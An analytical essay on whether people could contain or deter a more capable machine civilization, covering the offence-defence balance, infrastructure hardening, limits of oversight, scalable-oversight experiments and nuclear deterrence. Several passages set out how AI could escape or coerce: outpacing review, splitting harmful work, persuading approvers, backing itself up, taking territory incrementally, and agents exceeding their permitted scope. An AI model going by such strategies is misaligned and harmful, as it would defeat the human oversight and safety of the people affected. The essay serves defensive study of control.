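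Another reply is that the Spaniards did not win alone, since native allies, many of them enemies of the Aztecs, may have made up 98% of Cortés's army. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were important but thinks they make the precedent more worrying, because an AI could also recruit people against each other. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and that their writers had every reason to make themselves look good, so the story of a few hundred men defeating an empire comes partly from the winners. Even allowing for all these objections, the conquest still suggests that a technological edge is most dangerous when the weaker side is divided, and people facing machines would be divided among nearly two hundred governments.

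Ethiopia was far more united when Italy invaded in 1895. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles, some of them from Italy. At Adwa in March 1896 he had roughly 100,000 men against about 17,000 on the Italian side. Under the square law, each Italian soldier would have had to be about 35 times as effective as an Ethiopian one to offset odds of about six to one, and against an army with rifles they were nowhere near that. The Italian columns also lost touch with each other during a night march, so the Ethiopians could fight them separately. The victory kept Ethiopia independent for about forty years, but the gap in weapons grew during that time. Italy came back in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months.

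After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, it hired foreign engineers, sent officials abroad to study, bought warships from Europe and built its own arms industry. It beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Copying worked because several rival countries were willing to sell, because Japanese engineers could learn how the technology worked, and because the technology changed slowly enough for a determined country to catch up in about fifty years. Any of these conditions could fail against a machine civilization. If the quality of machine weapons doubled every year and people took five years to copy each design, the machines' weapons would always be 32 times better than people's copies, unless people could speed up the copying with AI systems they controlled.

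North Korea's economy is perhaps a thousandth the size of the American one, and its nuclear arsenal is a small fraction of the American arsenal. Still, no American government has attacked it since its first nuclear test in 2006, presumably in part because even a few warheads reaching Seoul, Tokyo or an American city would be catastrophic. This is the most encouraging of the cases for people facing machines, since the weaker side doesn't need to keep pace in everything or be able to defeat the stronger one. But it's hard to tell how much the bomb contributes to deterrence. North Korea also has thousands of guns within range of the Seoul area and an alliance with China, and the United States did not invade it in the fifty years before it had a bomb. The two sides also understand the technology they both use, whereas a machine civilization might find and destroy weapons in ways its opponent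 hadn't thought of.

The Cold War is a worse precedent for containment than it first appears, because the United States and its allies did most of the containing and had the larger and more inventive economy. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed the policy in the 1940s, expected Soviet power to eventually break up or mellow if the West held firm. Waiting helped the West, but in the desert case it would help the opponent, which would gain on the people containing it every year.

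### The offence-defence balance

People could fall further behind the machines without losing if attacking were harder than defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If people spend $100 billion on defending their border and the machines would have to spend $300 billion to break through, the ratio is three, and people could hold out against a somewhat richer opponent. But if the machines' military spending doubled every year and human spending stayed the same, the machines could afford to break through about 19 months after the two budgets were equal. With a ratio of ten, it would take them a little over three years.

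The ratio can change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks on undiscovered software flaws. In both models, rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how equal improvement on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. A program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them separately, and the defenders fix whatever they find. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attackers find ten, but the defenders have fixed one of those, which leaves nine to exploit. If each side finds half, 25 are left. If each side finds 90%, only nine are left, because the defenders have fixed nearly everything. Border defence may work similarly, since a small army leaves gaps and a large enough one can cover the whole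 line.

This is good news for people only if both sides' efforts grow together and there is a limit to what the attackers can find. If the machines found 99 of the flaws while human defenders were still finding only half, about 50 would be open to attack. Machines might also discover kinds of flaw that no defender was looking for. The abstract of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* applies the result to uses of AI that essentially scale up existing capabilities, so it would not cover an entirely new weapon.

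The period in which defence was weakening could be especially bad. In a model of two states choosing how heavily to arm, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they have to spend heavily to deter attack and any wars that do happen are large. States do somewhat better when attack is very easy, because the wars are shorter and smaller. Shorter wars would be of little benefit to people if losing one to machines meant losing everything.

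### Hardening society

One proposal combines some of these ideas to make society itself harder to attack. Researchers at RAND hypothesize that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent AI. Their suggestions include keeping important systems off the internet, shielding them from radio signals, limiting how much data can leave them, and using strong encryption. They also suggest requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, so that an AI would have to persuade all of them.

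The best argument for hardening is that it doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. A water system that can survive a hostile AI can also survive a terrorist or an enemy government using an obedient AI. Hardening would help even if every attempt to make AI systems trustworthy had failed, or if someone had removed the safeguards from a model that anyone could download. Some defences also work even when the attacker is cleverer than the defender. For example, nobody can remotely operate a pump that has no remote control.

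Requiring several approvals can greatly reduce an AI's chance of success if each person decides independently. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading any one person and needed five people, its chance of success would be about 0.03%. But a forged order from their shared boss might fool all five at once. The AI could also keep trying, and after 1,000 independent attempts at those odds, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 27%.

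Human attackers have already beaten some of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. Encryption does not protect data if someone with the key gives it away. Defenders would also have a great deal to protect, including food, water, power stations, laboratories and self-driving cars, and an AI might not need to attack most of it. It could kill 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and threaten to continue unless the rest gave in.

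I think hardening is worth doing, mainly for the case where machines are mixed into the human economy and have to work through human systems to do harm. It would do much less against the desert state, which could build its own missiles or drones and destroy a power station without hacking it. Hardening would also take years, because utilities replace their equipment slowly and governments would have to retest every safeguard as the attackers improved. It therefore has to start early, but most governments have little reason to pay for it until they take the threat seriously.

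## Can people oversee an agent that outpaces them?

Oversight, unlike hardening, requires people to watch what machines are doing or planning, approve or refuse it, and step in when something goes wrong. It matters most when machines are mixed into the human economy, but it would also matter in the desert case if the machines had agreed to inspections.

### Speed, number and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could outpace a human one, summarised in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a person could do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

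Suppose an agent thinks 100 times faster than a person, and a committee needs one day to decide whether to approve its plan. The agent gets 100 days' worth of thinking in the meantime, which it could use to prepare for a refusal if it expected one. A three-month inquiry would give it about 25 years. People could make the agent wait, but its owner would lose 100 days of work for each day of waiting, and competitors who skipped the review would get ahead. People would still have most of a year to notice a factory that takes a year to build, so a fast agent is hardest to oversee when all its work happens on computers.

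Large numbers of agents create a different problem. If a million copies each took 100 actions a day, and a screening program wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. Dismissing them at ten minutes each would take about 2,100 people working full time. A large company could afford that, but the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's example would require more than 600,000 people. Copies could also divide a harmful project into pieces that each looked harmless.

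Extra time and staff help overseers much less when the agent's advantage is the quality of its thinking rather than its speed. In principle, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program without understanding its output. If a chess program uses a billion operations to choose a move, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 years to work through them, and would then know the move but not why it was good. An overseer in this position can judge the agent by its results, which may come too late, or by its explanations, which may not be honest.

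### Does an overseer need as many moves as the machine?

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described more exactly what a controller needs. Under his law of requisite variety, it must have at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. Suppose the machines in the desert can try to cross the line in three ways, and the guards have a different response that works against each.

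| Machines cross by | Guards block the road | Guards flood the tunnel | Guards shoot down aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Stopped | Get through | Get through |
| Tunnel | Get through | Stopped | Get through |
| Air | Get through | Get through | Stopped |

Guards with all three responses can contain the machines, but if they have no air defences, the machines can escape by flying. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that answering two different disturbances in the same way produces two different results, so at least one will be wrong. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least one response has to cover four or more disturbances, so the guards will end up with at least four different results.

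The law can also be written as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and V(E) the variety of results that remains. K is the variety that passive protection, such as a thick wall, absorbs without anyone responding. If we measure variety by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one case, 64 disturbances have a variety of 6 and eight responses have a variety of 3. If a wall absorbs 1, the remaining variety is at least 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, or at least four different results.

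Inventive machines would keep finding new ways to get past containment. If they found one every month and people needed a year to build a defence against each, about a dozen would always be open.

The law applies when each disturbance needs its own response, but one response often deals with many, so the law doesn't imply that an overseer has to be as clever as the machine or match its every move. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving about at random more or less often. Cutting off the electricity would likewise stop many different plans. An overseer also doesn't need a complete description of the machine. According to Psych Safety's summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby also covered how to regulate systems too large for anyone to specify fully.

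*The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a regulator needs to know which response to pick, as well as having enough of them. Guards with 100 possible responses, only one of which works, would succeed 1% of the time if they chose blindly. A quality advantage would hurt people most here, since they might have the right defence without knowing when to use it. People could also read too much into Ashby's law, because nobody has a list of everything a machine civilization might try. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, warns that applying the law to human institutions is more art than science.

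### A proof that no checker can be perfect

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. Its proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

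To see why, suppose somebody had written such a program, called Halt. Somebody else could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if Halt's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own text, either answer from Halt will be wrong, so Halt can't exist.

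Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would amount to a version of Halt:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can take any program and any input, and always finishes with a correct answer about whether running them would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because T is sealed off from the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
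4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A perfect harm checker would have to settle that question to decide whether this short program was safe.

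Watching the suspect program run in a sealed simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has done nothing harmful for a year might still do so later. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, points out in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people wouldn't know whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it.

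Alfonseca and colleagues move from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including harmful ones, on any input. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program it might run. They accept that an approximate checker is possible, but say that even the best one would have an error rate above zero.

### What the proof leaves open

The most important reply is that overseers don't need to judge every possible program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argues this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. In the same way, engineers often prove things about particular programs. CSER adds that designers could build an AI not to run arbitrary programs. It grants that complex AI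 systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

Checking a particular program can be hard even when the program is tiny. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the best five-state machine found so far, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the best possible. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it was. People eventually settled this particular case of an undecidable problem, but doing so took decades, even though the machines involved are vastly simpler than any AI system.

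The proof also doesn't apply to an overseer who accepts false alarms. A checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. That could be worthwhile for a system that controls a power grid, where approving one harmful program might be catastrophic, but few companies would accept it for ordinary software.

Another weakness of the proof is that it doesn't depend on intelligence, so it can't explain why a larger capability gap would make oversight harder. It applies even to programs for an old home computer, if we ignore the limits on its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca extends the conclusion to AI of human ability, and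 asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, yet employers supervise pilots and bank clerks well enough for most purposes. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but full control is a very high standard.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that extends Turing's to any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox (2024) disputes this use in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that the theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible.

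The proof also allows restricted systems that people can check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from parts already proven safe, combining them only in ways that keep them safe, and making every system stop after a fixed number of steps. A checker could then, in principle, try every input and look at every output, but in practice there would be far too many inputs. An input of only 300 bits, less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

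Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, which is to test each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a safe default. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a test that captures what people consider safe. They also warn that putting a checked model in a loop, so that it acts repeatedly as an agent, can destroy the safety guarantee.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted systems because they think problems like epidemics and climate change need machines that can run general programs and have access to the whole state of the world. CSER disagrees because real problems are not arbitrary. It is unclear who is right, but such restrictions can only help with machines that people design. A desert state would design its own successors and would have little reason to choose designs that human inspectors could verify.

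### Checking can be easier than inventing

An overseer doesn't always need to be as capable as the agent, because many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it, and a small program can check each step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language.

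Checking has to be very quick to keep up with a fast agent, however. Suppose a person can check a piece of work in a tenth of the time they would need to do it. An agent 100 times faster than a person would produce 100 hours of human work every hour. Checking that work would take ten hours, so the agent would need ten reviewers. One reviewer could keep up only if checking took no more than 1% of the time a person would need to do the work.

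Some answers are also hard to check in any amount of time. An engineer can test whether a new chip does the calculations it is supposed to do, but it is much harder to establish that the chip never does anything else, because that means ruling out every hidden function. It is also hard to check a medicine whose effects appear after ten years, or advice about how to negotiate with the machines. Oversight is strongest where people can quickly detect a wrong answer, which they often can't do for the decisions that matter most to a civilization.

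### Controlling what the machines run on

Overseers could also limit a machine's resources without understanding its thoughts. Alfonseca and colleagues list several of Bostrom's proposals for limiting an AI's capabilities, including stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. People could do something similar by rationing electricity and chips. If each chip needs one kilowatt, including cooling, a 100-megawatt supply can't run more than 100,000 of them, however capable the software is, and an inspector can verify the power draw with a meter.

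This is a good example of a single response that covers many disturbances. It also directly limits how many copies can run and how fast, since cutting the chips by 90% would leave a tenth as many copies running at the same speed. But the machines could do more with a fixed power supply as their algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the same chips could do 27 times as much after three years. People would have to keep cutting the supply to hold the machines' abilities steady.

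People can restrain the machines by controlling their supply of power and chips, but only until the machines become self-sufficient. This control could weaken earlier if hospitals, banks and water systems came to depend on the machines, because switching the machines off would then hurt people too. If a government took a week to agree to cut the power, an agent thinking 100 times faster than people would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan for it. The government would do better to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown and to make the shutdown automatic.

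### Using AI to watch AI

People could give the job of oversight to other AI systems, which would remove much of the disadvantage in speed and number. An AI overseer that thinks 100 times faster than a person can watch an agent of the same speed, and a company could run a million such overseers. But somebody has to check the overseers, and people who can't follow what the agent is doing may not be able to tell whether an overseer is judging it correctly or honestly. Adding another AI to check the overseer raises the same problem. Melo and colleagues describe a version of this regress for computers, in which proving things about one machine takes a much bigger machine, and proving things about that one takes a bigger machine still.

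The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that choosing an overseer poses a dilemma. An overseer much weaker than the agent will have blind spots where the agent can misbehave. An overseer strong enough to avoid them is itself a general AI, so people have the same trouble certifying it. They can add more levels of oversight, but the top level will always lack an overseer.

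The argument assumes that every overseer can rewrite itself without restriction, and it requires a guarantee that holds through all later changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system, and that a system nobody can certify may still be safe. People could therefore stop the regress, at least for practical purposes, at a long-tested overseer that they no longer allow to change. But if the agents kept improving, a fixed overseer would fall behind, and people would have to replace it with a stronger one that they had tested less.

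One proposed solution is for people to use a weak AI they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this would work. The researchers had AI models play four games in which an overseer tried to catch or stop an opponent, and measured how success depended on each side's general ability. They used Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

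| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game, and success rates fell further against even stronger opponents.

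A chain of AI overseers, each checking a slightly stronger one, helps only if checking is easier than deceiving when both sides are equally able. If an opponent is 1,000 points stronger than the first overseer, but the game favours overseers by 800 points, then by the formula Engels and colleagues use, a single step succeeds 24% of the time, while five steps of 200 points all succeed 86% of the time. Without the 800-point advantage, a single step succeeds 0.3% of the time, and five steps succeed less than 0.1% of the time because every step has to work.

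Engels and colleagues found that whether general ability helped the overseer or the opponent more depended on the game. In Debate, better models made better judges but not more persuasive opponents. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, mainly because better models more often wrote hidden flaws that worked. This suggests that people should design oversight tasks so that extra ability helps the overseer more.

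The percentages are rough estimates from curves fitted to games between models available by early 2025. AI systems acted as the overseers, and the researchers instructed their opponents to behave badly. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. Still, AI agents exceeded their permitted scope several times in 2026, so oversight can already fail with systems far short of a machine civilization.

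Even a low failure rate adds up when containment has to last. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if each round of oversight had the same chance of failing and a single failure were permanent. With a 1% chance of failure per round, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 rounds. If each new generation of machines needs one round, that would take 69 years with yearly generations but less than six with monthly ones. Slowing from monthly to yearly generations would extend control slightly more than cutting the chance of failure per round to a tenth.

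## When does a nuclear threat deter, and would it deter machines?

If people can't watch the machines closely enough to stop an attack, they might still persuade the machines not to start one. During the Cold War, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished defence, which reduces an enemy's capability to do damage, from deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions (Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). Deterring machines would therefore depend on how they make decisions, which people understand much less than human decision-making.

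### What a threat needs

A threat to retaliate must meet several conditions to deter machines. The machines must understand which action would bring retaliation. People must be able to retaliate, and the machines must believe that they would. The retaliation must destroy something the machines value. Finally, the machines must expect to be safe if they hold back. Schelling stressed this last condition because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply.

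A border makes the first condition fairly easy to meet. Schelling observed that "stop where you are" is a simple demand, while "go back" leaves open how far. A demand that the machines stop improving their weapons would be much harder to enforce. They would already be doing it, so people would have to make them change course, which Schelling called compellence. That would require setting a deadline, defining what counted as an improvement, and probably acting first. Nuclear threats are therefore better suited to defending a desert border than to stopping the capability gap from growing.

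Even a border can have loopholes. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) warns that no finite number of words can describe exactly what a government wants, so an opponent may meet the stated terms but do just as much harm as if it had broken them. Machines might tunnel under the line, or pay human companies to mine the land beyond it. Myerson suggests stating general principles and letting independent observers judge whether each side has kept to them, but it is hard to see who could be neutral between people and machines.

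Myerson also gives a way to measure the last condition. A threat's deterrent value is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance without one. If the machines expected a 50% chance of a nuclear strike after crossing the line and a 40% chance if they stayed behind it, only the 10-point difference would discourage them from crossing. Politicians who promised to eventually destroy the machines would therefore weaken the deterrent. Myerson thinks strong countries have more trouble convincing others of their restraint, while weak countries have more trouble convincing others of their resolve. People might face the first problem and then the second as the machines overtook them.

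### When an attack stops being worth it

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, describes deterrence as convincing an opponent that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of acting. The expected punishment depends on how bad it would be and how likely it seems. In a simple form, retaliation deters an attack if

p × s × V > G

where p is the chance of retaliation, s is the share of what the attacker values that retaliation would destroy, V is the total value of what the attacker has, and G is the gain from attacking.

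Suppose the machines would gain 20% of their total value by seizing the land around the desert, and they expect a 50% chance of retaliation. Dividing 20% by 50% gives 40%, so retaliation would have to destroy more than 40% of what they value to deter them. If the chance of retaliation rose to 80%, destroying a little over 25% would be enough. If it fell to 20%, retaliation would have to destroy more than everything they value, so no arsenal could deter the attack.

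This formula assumes that the machines keep the land even if people retaliate. A version by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, counts the gain only if people don't retaliate. In the same example, the machines would have only a 50% chance of keeping their 20% gain, so retaliation would need to destroy just over 20%. People could therefore strengthen deterrence if they could deny the machines the use of whatever they took.

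The calculation also has to include what the machines expect to happen if they don't attack. Jervis argues that states often overlook this. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 fought the United States partly because they expected their positions to get much worse if they did nothing, while American leaders thought both countries could tolerate the status quo. If the machines expected to lose 30% of their value by staying in the desert, perhaps because people were cutting off their water, they would gain 50% by attacking rather than 20%. With a 50% chance of retaliation, even the threat of total destruction would not deter them.

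### How backups weaken the threat

Machines can reduce the share of what they value that retaliation would destroy much more easily than people can. Suppose half of what the machines value is knowledge, including their designs, memories and trained AI models, and the other half is industry. They have 100 sites, each holding a different 1% of the knowledge and 1% of the industry, and human retaliation would destroy 60 of them. The table shows what happens as the machines add precautions one at a time, assuming a 50% chance of retaliation.

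| What the machines have done | Share of total value destroyed | Expected loss | Does this deter an attack worth 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Stored a copy of all their knowledge at every site | 30% | 15% | No |
| Also spread their industry over 200 sites | 15% | 7.5% | No |
| Also built spare factories that replace half the lost industry | 7.5% | 3.75% | No |

Copying is probably the easiest of these precautions. In an invented example, if each storage site held one copy and retaliation had a 90% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy would be 35% with ten sites but only 0.5% with fifty. People can copy books and designs too, but they can't restore a dead population from storage.

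Stored copies are of no use without computers to run them, so people could threaten things that take longer to replace, such as chip plants and power stations. How much losing these would hurt the machines depends partly on their patience. If their industry doubled every year, losing three-quarters of it would set them back about two years. That delay might matter a great deal to a machine racing a rival, but little to one planning for the next thousand years.

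### What would machines hate to lose?

People might not know what to threaten. Jervis points out that nobody could have coerced the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot by threatening to destroy his cities. A threat can even encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. When Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property, both factions thought American intervention would help them and began harassing Americans. Machines similarly might not mind a war that ruined the climate, if it damaged farms more than factories.

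People also can't look up what an AI system values. Goldstein notes that AI systems don't get their goals directly from developers but learn them through training that developers don't fully understand. However, he also describes a reason to expect some common ground, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. More power and resources will usually help a system achieve its ultimate goals, whatever they are. A machine civilization that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to build monuments would both need chips, electricity and metal, so a threat to destroy these could matter to either.

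Death might be much less frightening to machines that can be copied than it is to people. If a robot is destroyed and its software restarts from last night's copy, it loses a day of memories. Some systems might still care whether a particular copy kept running, and nobody knows whether future ones will. But deterrence can work without a fear of death, because it requires only that the machines prefer one outcome to another, just as a company avoids an investment that would probably bankrupt it.

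The threat also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Schelling remarked that the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle but might work against its owner. Similarly, he noted that the bombing of London in 1940 frightened Londoners, but that for Churchill's government it mostly caused late trains and lost work, and a few casualties were not going to coerce it. A central machine planner might see the loss of a million robots the same way. It would be more likely to respond to a threat against the system that builds them.

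People could try to make the stakes clearer. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish "price lists" for attacks. For each human city, the list might name a group of machine data centres that people would destroy if the machines attacked that city. Goldstein also suggests that AI systems with physical bodies would have more to lose, which would make it easier to agree on limits. But a price list works only while people can destroy what is on it, and the machines might move anything they valued out of a listed data centre.

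Governments have doubted before that deterrence would work against unusual opponents. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration said in its National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager (2024), in *Deterring Terrorism*, reports that one reason people gave was that terrorists are irrational and so don't weigh costs against benefits. Machines might weigh costs and benefits very carefully but find that people had little to threaten them with.

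### One opponent or many

"The machines" might be a single planner, a vast number of identical copies, or a collection of rival systems with something like a government. A single planner would be the simplest to deter, because it would both decide whether to attack and bear all the losses.

Deterrence would be harder against many factions. Suppose one of ten launched an attack and people retaliated against all ten equally. The attacking faction would keep the whole gain but suffer only a tenth of the damage. Unless the other nine could restrain it, they would face the same punishment however they behaved, and by Myerson's measure such a threat has no deterrent value. Punishing only the guilty faction would be better, but people would first have to identify it, probably within hours and against opponents that could fake the evidence.

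Divisions among the machines could also help people. Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of a man who holds off a mob of twenty with six bullets. Together they could overpower him, but nobody wants to be among the first six. Rival machine factions might each wait for another to attack first and take the retaliation. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with different designs, to make it harder for them to coordinate. The analogy would not apply to identical copies that shared a goal and didn't mind which of them survived.

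### Reading human resolve, or refusing to listen

Even human leaders often misjudge each other's resolve. According to Jervis, many Japanese leaders in 1941 expected the United States to fight after Pearl Harbor but thought it would settle for a limited war. Hitler likewise expected Britain and France to declare war over Poland and then stop fighting once Poland fell. In both cases, the leaders found the threat of war credible but not the threat of a long war.

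Machines might judge people's intentions better than human opponents do. They could study every speech a president had given and perhaps intercept private messages too. This would help people whose threats were sincere, since the machines would be more likely to believe them, but it would expose a bluff. Suppose a president publicly promised certain retaliation but would actually order it only 10% of the time. A human opponent might guess 50% and decide not to attack. A machine that knew the true figure would go ahead with an attack worth 20% of its total value, because a 10% chance of complete destruction is an expected loss of only 10% of that value.

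Machines might also be worse at predicting what people will do. Goldstein expects AI systems and people to analyse information differently, which could lead them to different predictions from the same evidence. An AI might correctly work out that retaliation would be irrational but fail to predict that an angry government would order it anyway.

The machines could also try to make themselves immune to threats by starting an expansion that nobody could call back, for example with robots that accept no further orders. Threatening to retaliate would then be pointless, since the machines couldn't stop the robots. Schelling observed that a threat can't work on someone who can't understand it or can't control himself, and that the other side probably won't even make it. Giving up control on purpose would resemble what he called burning bridges, in which an army destroys its own way of retreat so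 that the enemy knows the army has to fight.

This could go badly for the machines. They would have to convince people that the expansion was unstoppable, and people who couldn't verify their software might think the machines were bluffing. If people had already made their own retaliation unstoppable, the result would be a war that neither side wanted. An AI might adopt a general policy of ignoring threats in the hope that nobody would bother to make them, but this works best against opponents who make threats only when they expect to gain from them, and people sometimes retaliate out of revenge even when it gets them nothing.

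### Would people ruin their own planet?

The machines may doubt that anyone would order retaliation that would devastate the planet people live on. Suppose that people would lose 1% of everything they have if they gave up a valley, and 60% in a nuclear war. A government would then give up the valley unless it believed that doing so had more than a 60% chance of eventually leading to the loss of everything.

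The threat of nuclear retaliation would be more believable if the machines were already trying to kill everyone, because people would then have little left to protect. But if an attack killed only most people, the survivors would have a strong reason not to retaliate, since doing so might destroy the food supply they needed. The machines could exploit this by offering to spare the survivors.

Schelling thought a threat could deter even if carrying it out would also hurt the side making it. He retold a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who makes bombs for anarchists always carries explosives. The London police leave him alone only because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. A government with voters and allies would find it harder to acquire such a reputation, and Schelling doubted that a government that had to look responsible could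 seem reckless forever.

The machines could also avoid testing the threat directly. They might take one small valley, wait a year, and take another, so that no single step was worth a nuclear war. Schelling compared tactics like this to a driver who nudges another car out of the way instead of speeding towards it. Yamashita describes a similar worry from the Cold War, known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that nobody will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

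People could threaten smaller punishments, such as destroying a single remote factory, worth 2% of what the machines had, whenever the machines took a valley. If the machines thought this was 90% likely, their expected loss would be 1.8%, which is enough to deter a seizure worth 1%. This threat is more believable than a larger one because carrying it out would do people much less harm, although the machines might still retaliate.

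### Leaving something to chance

A government can also address the credibility problem by threatening a risk of war instead of certain war. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government might not choose to start a nuclear war over a valley, but it could put its forces on alert and send troops to the line, knowing that a false alarm or a panicked officer might start one anyway. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts how Schelling later illustrated this with two climbers roped together near the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one could move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

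Suppose each seizure of a valley creates a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would destroy 40% of what the machines value. The expected loss from each seizure is 2% of what they value, so the risk deters them from taking a valley worth 1%. If they ignored the risk and took twenty valleys, the chance of at least one war would be about 64%. Taking the first few without a war would not show that it was safe. Schelling compared this to surviving a turn of Russian roulette.

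If the same war would also destroy 60% of what people have, they would be accepting an expected loss of 3% to protect a valley worth 1%. Accepting that risk makes sense only if it stops the machines from taking many more valleys. The threat also relies on neither side being fully in control. Machines that understood human forces well enough might learn to take a valley without setting off the accidents people were counting on.

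Automatic retaliation would make the threat much firmer. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling agreed that if people could make their retaliation unavoidable, and were sure that the other side understood this and could control itself, they would probably never have to retaliate. But he doubted that an American government could convince anyone that it wouldn't reconsider at the last moment.

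In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. It was designed to let a small crew in a bunker order a launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew had lost contact with the leadership. Soviet leaders kept it secret, so it could reassure them but do little to deter the United States. The system still depended on people, for good reason. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and a fully automatic system might have launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was a false alarm.

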